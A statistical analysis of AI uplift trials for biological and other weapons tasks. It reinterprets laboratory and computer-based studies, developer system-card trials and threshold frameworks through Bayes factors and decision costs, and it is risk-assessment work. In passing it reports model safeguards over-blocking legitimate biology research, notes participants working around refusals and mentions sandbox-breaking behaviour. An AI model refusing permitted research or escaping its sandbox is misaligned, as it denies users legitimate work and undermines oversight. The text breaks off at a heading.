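Nearly all of the evidence against the planned scenario is evidence that the tasks were harder than the study's planners thought. Keeping the planned risk ratio of 2.15 but setting the control rate to its best-fitting value reduces the Bayes factor against uplift from 15 trillion to 3. Even a scenario with no uplift fits about 49,000 times worse than a common rate of 5.9% if it assumes 18.8% success in both groups. The median forecasts of 12% and 27% fit poorly for the same reason, because the factor against them is about 860,000 for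 the two rates as stated but only 3.4 for the ratio between them.

The plan's assumptions about where AI would help were also wrong. The predicted success rate with AI rose from 58.5% to 85.5% in cloning, but only from 53% to 58% in cell culture. In the trial, AI users did better at cell culture and slightly worse at cloning. A single comparison of planned and observed completion rates hides this evidence about which tasks AI made easier in 2025.

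Readers who see a claim that a result "refuted" an uplift forecast should therefore check which part of the forecast failed. A forecaster who misjudged how hard the tasks were but got the ratio right would look just as bad on the completion rates as one who got the ratio wrong.

### Averaging over many possible uplifts

Few people believe that uplift is either exactly 2 or nonexistent. A more realistic hypothesis includes several possible sizes of uplift, each with its own probability, and the Bayes factor then depends on how well those sizes predict the data on average.

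Someone might think that any uplift is equally likely to have a risk ratio of 1.4, 2, 3 or 5. The trial result is 1.4, 2.6, 7.2 and 39 times less probable under these ratios than under no uplift, so its probabilities relative to no uplift are about 0.72, 0.39, 0.14 and 0.03. Their average is 0.32, so the factor favouring no uplift is 1/0.32, or 3.1. Averaging the four factors instead would wrongly give 12, because the risk ratio of 5, which fits the result worst, would dominate the average. Someone who thought small uplifts more likely, with weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, would get a factor of 2.3.

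A Bayes factor can also be computed for a continuous range of uplift sizes. The calculation is easiest with the logarithm of the risk ratio, which is 0 for no uplift and 0.69 for a doubling. The observed value is −0.24, and its standard error is √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76), or 0.65. Treating this estimate as normally distributed reproduces the Bayes factor of 2.6 for a doubling, so the approximation works well enough here.

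Dienes offers three simple shapes for the prior on the effect: a uniform prior when there is a natural maximum, a normal prior when a particular size is expected, and a half-normal prior, which favours small effects, when only the direction and a rough size are expected. For the half-normal, he suggests setting the standard deviation to the expected effect size. The planned risk ratio of 2.15 is an obvious candidate, since the researchers chose it before they had any data. It gives a Bayes factor of 1.9 in favour of no uplift.

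He also advises checking whether the conclusion holds under priors of different shapes. A normal prior centred on 2.15 gives a Bayes factor of 2.6, and a uniform prior extending to twice the expected log risk ratio (a risk ratio of about 4.6) gives 2.5. All three Bayes factors are weak evidence, so the choice among these priors doesn't change the conclusion.

This holds even though the AI group did worse. In one of Dienes's examples, a theory predicts that a bad mood lowers a test score by up to 20 points, and the experiment has a standard error of 10. The Bayes factor in favour of no effect is only 1.7 if both groups score the same, and 2.3 if the difference is five points in the wrong direction.

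### How a vague prior produces evidence for no effect

The width of the prior matters much more than its shape. This table applies half-normal priors of different widths to the same nine completions.

| Expected risk ratio (sets the prior's width) | 95% of the prior lies below | Factor favouring no uplift | Posterior probability of uplift, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 42% |
| 2.15 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 35% |
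| 4 | 15 | 3.0 | 25% |
| 10 | 91 | 4.8 | 17% |
| 1,000 | about 760,000 | 14 | 7% |

The prior in the last row rules out hardly anything in advance, but most of its probability is on uplifts of a hundredfold or more, which predict the data very badly. These lower the average likelihood under the uplift hypothesis, so the Bayes factor favors no uplift, even though the small uplifts that the prior also includes fit the data about as well as no uplift does. If the expected risk ratio is above 4, an analyst could use nine successes to report "substantial evidence for no uplift" by Jeffreys's convention.

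Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Villa and Walker's *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2015) describes the form that matters most for small trials, in which the posterior probability of no effect tends to one as the prior on the effect becomes more uncertain. A wide enough prior can therefore make almost any result favour no effect.

In the better-known form of the paradox, the p-value stays the same while the sample grows, and the Bayes factor increasingly favours no effect. This happens because even a tiny effect is statistically significant in a huge sample, but a tiny effect is closer to zero than to the large effects that are likely under a wide prior. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) cites a test of extrasensory perception with a p-value of 0.003 and a Bayes factor of 12 in favour of no effect. No uplift study so far is large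 enough for this to be a serious concern, but wide priors can produce misleading Bayes factors at any sample size.

Another trap is that data can favour no effect over a vague alternative while also favouring various specific effects over no effect, as *Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?* (2019) argues. In Active Site's cell culture task, for example, the AI group succeeded 1.25 times as often as the control group. The data favour a true ratio of 1.25 over no uplift by a little over 4 to 1, which is the comparison most favourable to uplift because it uses the observed ratio as the hypothesis. But with a half-normal prior scaled to a tenfold uplift, the same data favour no uplift by about 2.2 to 1.

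A tenfold uplift in cell culture is impossible, though. The control group succeeded 55% of the time, and a success rate can't exceed 100%, so the true risk ratio can't be much above 1.8. With a prior spread evenly over the logarithm of the ratio from 1 (no uplift) to 1.8, the data favour uplift by about 2.2 to 1. The vague prior made the same data favour no uplift because it included impossible ratios.

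Dienes recommends basing the prior on effects that are plausible for the question at hand, and he shows that a maximum is often easier to justify than a minimum. In one of his examples, which is about whether imagining a golf swing improves it, the gain from real practice sets the upper limit because imagining the swing is unlikely to help more than practising it. An uplift study could set a maximum in the same way by adding a group of novices who work alongside an experienced biologist. If a model is unlikely to help more than a human expert who is there in person, that group's gain would cap the prior. Active Site had no such group, and until a study includes one, planning assumptions and forecasts made beforehand are the best available guide to plausible effects.

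A reader can't use the pooled model's estimate of 1.42 for a typical task as the expected uplift in a prior for the primary endpoint. The estimate is based partly on these nine people's results, so using it would count those results twice. Dienes warns against setting a prior from the same effect that it will be used to test.

Another proposed way to avoid the paradox is to replace the hypothesis of *exactly* no uplift with an interval. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) notes that one prior can then cover both hypotheses, and the paradox disappears. But a very small interval leaves the paradox essentially unchanged, according to *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013). For misuse risk, the natural interval is everything below the smallest uplift of concern, and the useful number is the probability that the true uplift exceeds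 that threshold.

### Updating an elicited prior on the risk ratio

To get that probability, an analyst can start from one prior over all risk ratios and update it directly. Suppose experts, asked before the trial, gave a median risk ratio of 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. This prior is invented, but the forecasts of 12% and 27% imply a similar ratio. Under it, the risk ratio has a 95% chance of being between 0.75 and 5.3, and an 8% chance of being below 1, which would mean that AI makes novices worse.

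The evidence is the pooled model's 95% interval for a typical task, 0.74 to 2.62. (The primary endpoint's interval also ends at 2.62, by coincidence.) On the log scale, the pooled interval runs from −0.30 to 0.96, with a midpoint of 0.331. Dividing its width by 3.92 gives a standard deviation of 0.323.

With two normal distributions, the posterior mean is an average weighted by precision, which is one divided by the squared standard deviation:

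1. The prior has a mean of 0.693, the logarithm of 2, and a precision of 1/0.5² = 4.
2. The data have a mean of 0.331 and a precision of 1/0.323² ≈ 9.6.
3. The posterior mean is (4 × 0.693 + 9.6 × 0.331)/13.6 ≈ 0.437, which is a risk ratio of 1.55.
4. The posterior standard deviation is 1/√13.6 ≈ 0.271, which gives a 95% credible interval of about 0.91 to 2.63.

The table compares this with an update on the primary endpoint alone, using its log estimate of −0.24 and standard error of 0.65.

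| | Prior | After the pooled tasks | After the primary endpoint alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median risk ratio | 2.00 | 1.55 | 1.42 |
| Chance of any uplift | 92% | 95% | 81% |
| Chance of more than twofold uplift | 50% | 17% | 19% |
| Chance of more than threefold uplift | 21% | 0.7% | 3% |

The pooled task results should make the experts slightly more confident that AI helps and much more confident that it doesn't help enormously. People who argue over whether a trial "found uplift" miss that the same result can raise the probability of some uplift and lower the probability of a very large one. The trial is reassuring if the smallest uplift of concern is a tripling, but not if it is a gain of 20% or 30%.

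A wide prior distorts the posterior far less than it distorts a Bayes factor. If the experts had started with almost no idea of the risk ratio, the posterior would follow the pooled estimate, with a median of about 1.4 and an 85% chance of some uplift. Experts with stronger priors would still disagree afterward, but less than before. Those who started with a median of 5 and the same standard deviation would end up with a median of 2.0 and a 7% chance of a tripling, down from 85%.

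The result depends on several approximations:

- The calculation treats the pooled interval as normal on the log scale. This seems adequate, since it implies an 85% chance that AI helps, and the full model gave 85.5%.
- The interval isn't pure data. Hong and colleagues had already combined the results with a weak prior, whose exact form the paper doesn't give, and adding a second prior counts some prior opinion twice. If their prior was equivalent to a normal distribution centred on no uplift with a standard deviation of 1, removing it would raise the median to 1.60 and the chance of a tripling to 1.3%.
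- The interval may be too narrow, because the pooling was post hoc. If it were half as wide again, the chance of a tripling would be about 4%.
- The interval applies to a typical task. With the model's interval for the core sequence, 0.69 to 2.35, the median is 1.45 and the chance of any uplift is 92%.

The evidence therefore does not support a figure as precise as "under 1%" for the probability of a tripling, and "a few per cent at most" is safer. That probability still falls from 21% under all of these changes.

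### One set of people, two directions

The primary endpoint lowers the estimated chance of any uplift from 92% to 81%, while the pooled tasks from the same trial raise it to 95%.

Part of the explanation is that the core sequence required success at all three tasks, and most people failed at cloning, where the AI group had no advantage. AI users did better at cell culture, but those who then failed at cloning still counted as failures on the primary endpoint. The pooled model counts the gains in cell culture, virus production and RNA quantification whether or not the same person completed the other tasks.

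The rest is probably luck. If two more AI users had finished, the shortcut above would have given a factor of 1.4 against a doubling instead of 2.5. The two results are also statistically compatible, because the nine completions are only about 1.4 times more probable at the observed risk ratio of 0.79 than at 1.32, the pooled model's estimate for the core sequence.

The primary endpoint is more relevant to an attacker who must complete every step alone, because the practical gain may be small if AI helps with two steps and the third still stops nearly everyone. The pooled estimate is still the better basis for a numerical update because it is more precise.

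The pooled interval and the primary endpoint can't be used as separate pieces of evidence, because the nine people who completed the core sequence are also in the pooled data, where each contributes a success in cell culture, cloning and virus production. Updating the elicited prior on the pooled interval and then again on the primary endpoint would lower the median from 1.55 to 1.40 and the chance of a tripling from 0.7% to about 0.1%, but the second update would count the same nine people again.

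## A trial on computer-based biology tasks that found a fourfold gain

In February 2026, eight days after Active Site published its laboratory result, another uplift study reported that AI had made novices about four times as accurate at biology tasks. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran the study. Participants answered hard questions and wrote code on computers, but they never handled cells or liquids. The gain is far too large to be due to chance. How much it should raise an estimate of laboratory uplift depends on how closely success on computer-based tasks predicts success in the laboratory, and nobody has measured that well.

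### Design and results

Zhang, Knight and colleagues studied two groups of novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The first group was ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film, who worked through six sets of questions over two months. They alternated between the internet alone and the internet plus AI from one task to the next. The second group was 47 people who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI on the two remaining task sets, which involved coding and design, and most did a single task. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for most questions to 13 hours for a virology design task.

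AI users could choose among o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and other models. Active Site's participants had models of the same generation, so newer models don't explain the larger gain. Weaker safeguards don't explain it either, because the models in this trial sometimes refused, while Active Site's had no safety classifiers. Zhang and colleagues stress that 89.6% of AI users gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, but that figure comes from participants' written notes, so it includes anyone who didn't mention the subject.

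AI users did better on seven of the eight task sets. The table shows two of the question sets, one of the coding tasks, and the one set where they did not do better. The ratios are this report's own calculations.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| One coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
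| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

Long-Form Virology was the exception. The researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it, and they suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage. If so, AI may help much less once someone has the right source, but only about 15 people did this task.

The overall odds ratio is 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The abstract describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.5.

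Novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four question sets that had an expert baseline. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, experts scored 22.2%. The comparison favours the novices, though, because they had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had only 15 to 30.

The best models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On a set of molecular biology questions, a model alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. Most AI users tried to check what the models told them, and some presumably rejected correct answers as a result. On Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of expert knowledge, novices with AI beat the best model by 27.8% to 21.1%. But that set had only 18 questions, and a few participants had found questions from it online.

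### Why the study had so much power

Zhang and colleagues don't specify the model behind the 4.16. For other yes-or-no measures, they used a mixed logistic regression. Like Active Site's pooled model, it allows for differences in people's skill and in the difficulty of what they attempted. It estimates an average for each task set with and without AI, and takes the difference as the effect of AI. It can also allow AI to help some participants more than others.

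Easier tasks explain only a small part of the study's power. Adjusted accuracy without AI was about 5%, no higher than the share of Active Site's control group that finished the core sequence (6.6%). Success became common only among AI users, because the effect was so large.

The number of answers mattered more. Each participant in Active Site's trial contributed one result to the primary endpoint after eight weeks of work. In this trial, ten people gave nearly 400 answers, or twice that if the published number of people per question is for each condition separately. On four of the question sets alone, AI users must have given at least 55 correct answers, compared with nine completed sequences in all of Active Site's trial. Each of the ten people also worked under both conditions, so differences in ability between them largely cancelled out.

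On the log scale, the standard error of the odds ratio is about 0.245. For Active Site's primary endpoint it is 0.69, and matching the computer study's precision would take about eight trials of that size. An analysis this precise would detect an odds ratio of 2 roughly four times in five, whereas Active Site's researchers put their own chance at 36%. (The figures in this paragraph and the last are own calculations.)

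Six of the eight task sets depend on the same ten people, which limits the precision of the estimate. If the effect of AI varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, about one person in six has an odds ratio below 2.5. With ten people, the standard error for the average novice then cannot fall below 0.5/√10, or 0.16, however many questions they answer. Some participants had experience testing language models, so they may have used them better than an ordinary novice would.

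The design has weaknesses that collecting more answers would not fix. The ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order instead of a random one, and everyone knew when they had AI. Most of them earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, and they could stop once they felt they were making no progress, so people without AI may have given up sooner than a motivated attacker would. These problems could have inflated the estimate, but they are unlikely to account for most of a fourfold gain.

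### How both results can be true

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls the two studies complementary on the grounds that AI helps with knowledge while physical skill still holds novices back. This common reading explains why so few people succeeded in the laboratory, but not, by itself, why the *ratio* between the groups was so small.

Suppose that 5% of novices find a workable plan without AI and 20% find one with it, and that 30% of people with a workable plan can carry it out. Then 1.5% succeed in the laboratory without AI and 6% succeed with it, which is still a fourfold gain. A physical barrier that AI doesn't affect lowers both groups' success by the same proportion. The ratio would shrink only if the control group planned better in the laboratory than on the computer test, or if AI helped less with planning there.

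Active Site's trial probably didn't find a fourfold gain partly because its control group had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, so people who started with a bad plan could find a better one. More than half of the control group succeeded at cell culture, which made a fourfold gain on that task impossible. Poor advice from the models is another likely reason, since they often suggested the wrong materials for cloning.

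In computer-based tasks, a model can often produce the whole answer, and a novice only has to copy it. An expert has also written the question in the correct technical terms. In a laboratory, people have to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it before a model can help. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't do this or recognise a bad answer. The computer study offers some support, because even AI users who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time. Mistakes can also be more serious in a laboratory, where a wrong choice of materials can waste days of work, than on a test, where a wrong answer loses one mark.

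### The computer score as a stand-in

Researchers use a stand-in outcome when the outcome they care about is too slow or expensive to measure. A stand-in is useful only as far as changes in it predict changes in the real outcome. The following invented example shows how much that link matters.

Suppose that AI quadruples success on a computer test and that a share *s* of the gain carries over to the laboratory, measured on the log scale:

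expected laboratory risk ratio = 4^s

If *s* is 0, the test has no bearing on laboratory uplift. If *s* is 1, the whole gain carries over. Individual laboratory tasks won't follow the rule exactly, so the example allows a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale, which is a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The last two columns add Active Site's pooled estimate for a typical task, using the same normal approximation as for the elicited prior. (Own calculation.)

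| Share carried over | Median risk ratio, computer result only | Chance of more than a doubling | Median after adding the laboratory result | Chance of more than a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 4% | 1.2 | 2% |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 19% | 1.4 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 50% | 1.6 | 19% |
| 0.75 | 2.8 | 81% | 1.8 | 37% |
| 1 | 4.0 | 96% | 2.1 | 59% |

Before the laboratory trial, two people could have accepted the same fourfold gain on computer-based tasks and put the chance of a doubling in the laboratory at 4% and 96%, disagreeing only about how well the first predicts the second. The laboratory result brings their estimates closer, to 2% and 59%, but they remain far apart.

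The laboratory result is also evidence about how much of the computer-based gain carries over to laboratory work. The result is about eight times as likely if a quarter of the gain carries over as it is if all of it does, but it hardly distinguishes between shares of 0, 0.25 and 0.5. Someone who found all five shares equally plausible beforehand should lower the probability of full carry-over from 20% to 4%, and the probability of more than a doubling from 50% to 15%.

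The 0.25 figure comes from one pair of studies with different people, tasks and time limits, so it isn't a reliable constant to apply to the next model's test scores. The share could also be higher for an attacker who doesn't do the laboratory work personally. *From Protocol to Pipette* raises the untested case of a novice who uses AI to design an experiment and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which describes the coding tasks in the Scale AI study, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote instructions with which a laboratory robot successfully assembled DNA. This shows that the step is possible, but one demonstration isn't enough to estimate how often it would succeed.

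### Which evidence deserves more weight

The dispute over computer-based tests predates both studies. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI developers for the research organisation Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They concluded that the evaluations left largely untested the sceptics' two main objections, that making a weapon takes hands-on skill and that it requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Models were approaching perfect scores on most of the published tests, but it was unclear what that meant for the risk.

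Ho and Berg argue that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. In the invented example, if AI gives no gain on the computer test, the expected laboratory risk ratio is 1 whatever share of the gain carries over. The larger the gain, the more the estimate depends on that unknown share. A low score isn't reassuring if the test leaves out something that AI does help with, or if the testers didn't get the model to perform at its full ability.

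They don't treat laboratory trials as conclusive either. A trial may overestimate uplift by supplying equipment that an attacker would struggle to obtain, or underestimate it by ending too early. Active Site's trial did both to some extent, since it provided a full laboratory and stopped after eight weeks.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks computer-based evaluations above theoretical arguments and below laboratory trials, with real incidents at the top. Its case for them is mostly practical, since a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and a fraction of that to run on each new model, whereas a laboratory trial with enough participants costs millions. SecureBio also thinks small laboratory experiments are hardly better than anecdotes, and that only Active Site's trial has been large enough so far. SecureBio builds such benchmarks,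 including the Virology Capabilities Test, so it stands to benefit from this argument, but it acknowledges that the link between scores and harm is "poorly understood".

Hong and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from their trial, that AI safety assessments need validation in the physical world. They acknowledge that benchmarks may overstate how much AI helps untrained novices, and that their own trial may understate what more skilled users could achieve.

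For novices using mid-2025 models, the laboratory trial deserves more weight because it measured the outcome directly, while the computer score is only a proxy for it. This advantage shrinks as new models are released.

SecureBio proposes to measure the link by looking for "correlates of uplift". The idea is modelled on the immune measurements that vaccine researchers use to predict protection. Researchers would go through the records of a laboratory trial, find where a model's advice helped or misled participants, and build computer tests of those points. If a newer model passed the tests, the researchers could estimate how many more participants would have succeeded with it.

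Rodriguez and colleagues' analysis of cloning in Active Site's trial allows a rough estimate of how much a better model might have helped. Of the 60 AI users who requested materials, 29 had a workable approach, and 41% of those 29 succeeded. If a better model had led all 60 to a workable approach and the success rate had stayed the same, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task. That is 32%, compared with 18% of the control group, or a risk ratio of about 1.8 (own calculation). This is probably an overestimate, because people who found a workable approach despite bad advice were likely to be more capable than the rest.

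## Developers' own trials judged against a danger threshold

A developer with a new model can't wait for a laboratory trial to show how well written answers predict practical ability. Anthropic has run quicker trials of written plans, with about ten people per group, and published them in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These trials are about as small as the laboratory pilots, but Anthropic uses them for a different purpose, which is to check whether the results rule out a specific level of uplift that it would consider dangerous.

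Few developers publish anything similar. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic. It did not list OpenAI's 2024 trials of GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

### Attack plans written with Claude Opus 4

In its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), Anthropic describes a trial in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Each group had eight to ten participants. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had one of the two models with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

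| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Internet and Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic judged that uplift of 5 times or more, or a gain of 0.8 in the raw score, would create significant additional risk, while uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both came in below the 2.8 limit, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic nevertheless decided that Opus 4 was too close to the limit to rule out danger, so it switched on stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, for that model. It released Sonnet 4 under the ordinary safeguards, ASL-2.

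If the control group's score of 25% was accurate, no group could have reached the upper limit. That would have required five times the control score, or 125%, and the maximum is 100%. The lower limit corresponds to a score of 70%, seven points above the 63% that Opus 4's users scored.

### Ruling out a level of uplift

Anthropic's results don't say what the ± figures measure. If they are standard deviations between participants, and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If they are 95% margins of error on the averages, it runs from 1.4 to 4.4. (They are unlikely to be standard errors, because then nearly everyone would have scored close to 0 or 100%. These are own calculations, as are all the other intervals and probabilities in this section unless a source is named.)

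Both intervals exclude 1, so Opus 4 almost certainly helped people write better plans. But a model can help a little without being dangerous, so the decision about how to release it depends on whether the uplift could be above the limit of 2.8. Both intervals extend well past that limit.

If a developer must rule out dangerous uplift, rather than wait for someone to demonstrate it, a small, noisy trial is a reason to add safeguards. Such a trial is usually too imprecise to rule the uplift out, which is also why it tends to fail an equivalence test.

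The same estimate can therefore support opposite decisions. Take the ratio of 2.53 and treat the ± figures as standard deviations:

| Participants per group | 95% interval | Chance that the true ratio exceeds 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.8 to 3.6 | 29% |
| 200 | 2.3 to 2.7 | 0.5% |

(The last column treats all ratios as equally plausible on the log scale before the trial.) Anthropic could have said with some confidence that Opus 4's uplift on this task was acceptable if it had got the same estimate with 200 people per group instead of nine.

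If the ± figures are standard deviations, the chance of exceeding 2.8 is 0.5% for Sonnet 4 and 29% for Opus 4. If they are margins of error, the chance is about 5% for Sonnet 4 and 36% for Opus 4. So a single small trial gave reasonable grounds for treating the two models differently.

### Two trials with trained biologists

Anthropic's next trials tested experts. The Claude Opus 4.5 card (2025) reports that biologists with doctorates wrote a step-by-step protocol for a difficult virology task, ten with the model and eleven with only the internet. Anthropic registered two warning signs in advance: an average score more than twice the control group's, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures per protocol out of a possible 18. The group with the model scored 1.97 times the control group's average and had 5.8 critical failures per protocol, so neither threshold was crossed.

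An estimate of 1.97 is just below the first warning sign, but the true ratio could still be above 2. If the standard deviation of scores between people was 0.13, as it may have been in the earlier trial, the chance of a true ratio above 2 is about 45%.

The ratio also understates the improvement between models. In an earlier trial of the same kind, experts using Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as the control group. The published scores and ratios imply that the gain over the control group rose by nearly half, from 0.22 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio rose much less because the control group also scored higher in the later trial, where participants had four days instead of two.

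In 2026, Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos Preview, with twelve people using the model and six in the control group. The model users reportedly scored about 0.64 on average and the control group about 0.37, a ratio of roughly 1.7, though readings of the control score on the card's chart differ. Anthropic says the model users' protocols were significantly better than the control group's. The model users' protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the best had two. Any one of these failures would ruin the procedure, so none of these protocols would have worked as written.

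An average of 4.3 would have crossed the earlier warning threshold of 4.5, but by this time Anthropic had lowered the threshold to 1.8. It had said in the Opus 4.5 card that it might revise the earlier threshold, which it considered very conservative. It justified the new one by noting that the task had a published solution. The change mattered little, because Anthropic now used the trial as evidence about known weapons and was already applying safeguards against those. Still, outsiders can take little reassurance from a threshold that is moved as results approach it, even for a good reason.

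### Weighing the two mistakes

A limit on uplift doesn't tell a developer how sure it must be that a model is below it. As with the significance threshold in OpenAI's trial, that depends on how much worse a missed hazard would be than a false alarm. A developer should use stricter safeguards if

P × cost of missing dangerous uplift > (1 − P) × cost of unneeded safeguards

where P is the posterior probability that uplift exceeds the threshold. If missing dangerous uplift is ten times as bad as adding unneeded safeguards, the two sides balance when P is 1/11, or about 9%. If it is a hundred times as bad, they balance at about 1%.

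With P at 29% or more, Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards if missing the danger was at least about two and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Sonnet 4 didn't need them if missing the danger was ten times as bad. If it was a hundred times as bad, the answer depends on what the ± figures mean. These probabilities come from one written test, so a developer should combine them with other evidence. Anthropic also used the judgments of Deloitte specialists who questioned the models. They thought that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages and that Sonnet 4 did not help enough to matter.

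The estimated loss from missing the danger should include only the harm that the safeguards would have prevented, which is less than the whole harm if determined users can get around them. Unneeded safeguards also do harm, mostly to legitimate researchers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% because so many were false positives. (Fable is the widely available version of Anthropic's strongest model, and Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards.) According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), a later version of Fable made about 40% fewer biology blocks than its predecessor, but it still blocks most biology research tasks. When safeguards block fewer harmless requests, they are worth having at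 a lower probability of danger.

Suppose a developer has safeguards in place and estimates a 20% chance that its model's uplift exceeds the threshold. A trial then finds no significant difference, and somebody proposes removing the safeguards. The table assigns a loss of 1 to unneeded safeguards and a loss of 10 to missing dangerous uplift.

| Evidence | Chance of dangerous uplift | Expected cost without safeguards | Expected cost with safeguards |
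|---|---|---|---|
| No trial | 20% | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Null result, 36% power | 14% | 1.4 | 0.86 |
| Null result, 90% power | 2.6% | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The developer should keep the safeguards after the weak trial, because the null result lowered the probability of danger but not below the 9% threshold. A single trial would need at least 62% power for a null result to justify removing them. Two null results from independent trials with 36% power would still leave the probability at 10%, and a third would lower it to 7%.

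A developer that started with a 5% prior wouldn't have needed the safeguards in the first place at this ratio of costs, so disagreements about removing them may come from different priors.

### When significant results are too large

The Mythos Preview trial had only six people in its control group, so a difference would have to be large to reach significance. If the true gain is small, a trial of this size reaches significance only when chance inflates the estimate. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call this exaggeration a type M (magnitude) error.

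The table shows how bad it can be in a trial with twelve people in one group and six in the other. It assumes a one-sided test at the 5% level and scores that vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives the difference a standard error of 0.1. (Anthropic didn't publish the spread of its scores, so this figure is invented.)

| True gain | Power | Average estimate when significant | Average estimate when not significant |
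|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | 26% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 0.20 | 64% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 91% | 0.32 | 0.12 |

On average, the significant results overstate the true gain fourfold if it is 0.05, but hardly overstate it if it is 0.30. Someone worried about misuse who collects only significant results will therefore tend to overestimate uplift, while a sceptic who collects only null results will tend to underestimate it. When the true gain is 0.20, the null results average half that.

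If a developer publishes every trial it runs, the estimates are right on average, however small the trials are. Selecting results by their significance causes the exaggeration, so a sceptic may also go wrong by dismissing every significant result from a small trial as exaggerated. Suppose that a trial like this one finds a gain of 0.27, the difference between the two reported scores for Mythos Preview. This finding favours a true gain of 0.30 over one of 0.05 by about 11 to 1 if the developer would have published any result, but by just 1.5 to 1 if it would have published only a significant one.

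Anthropic has also published unimpressive results, such as a ratio of 1.32 for experts using Claude Sonnet 3.7, so selective publication is probably a smaller problem for its trials than for a literature in which only striking results appear. But nobody outside the company can check whether it has published all its trial results.

### Amazon's threshold exceedance framework

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues proposed "threshold exceedance criteria" for deciding whether a model gives dangerous uplift, and applied them to an unreleased model. The criteria require positive evidence of danger to conclude that a model is over the threshold, whereas Anthropic asks whether it can rule danger out.

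The first criteria define the study. Participants must have some relevant education without being experts, and their plans must cover the main stages of an attack intended to cause at least 100 casualties. (The nuclear scenario concerned smuggling material instead.) The remaining criteria test the model:

- People with the model must write materially better plans, by the rule of significance plus a 10% gain described earlier.
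- Experts must rate the model's teaching as expert-level in at least 10% of sampled conversations.
- More than 70% of the plans made with the model must have involved practical technical instruction from it.
- Experts' estimates of a plan's chance of success must exceed a rate taken from records of past plots.

A model counts as giving uplift under the framework only if it meets all of these criteria. The study had three groups in each of the four domains, most with about 45 people. One group planned without the model, another planned with it, and the third planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second.

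| Domain | Material uplift | Expert-level teaching | Estimated success above historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | For casualties, not for delivery |
| Biological | No | 19% | No |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | No |

Only the radiological domain met every criterion. In response, Amazon added training data and updated its content filters, and found in a retest that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The second column shows why expert-level answers are a poor measure of uplift. The model taught at an expert level about as often in the chemical domain as in the radiological one, but chemical plans written with it were not materially better.

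The study was large, but its rule for material uplift makes a negative result only weakly reassuring. Suppose the true gain on a measure is exactly 10% of the scale for both new and revised plans. The measure passes only if both estimates reach 10%, and each will fall short about half the time. The measure will therefore pass at most about half the time, and only about a quarter of the time if the errors in the two comparisons are independent. Only one of the study's many measures had to pass, which raises the chance of detecting uplift, but the Bonferroni correction lowers it.

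Requiring both comparisons to agree can also hide a real effect. In at least one domain, the model significantly improved plans in one comparison and significantly worsened them in the other. In the comparison of revised plans, nobody revised a plan without the model. Four more hours of work might have improved those plans anyway, which would exaggerate uplift, whereas requiring agreement tends to miss it.

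### Whether a model can pass

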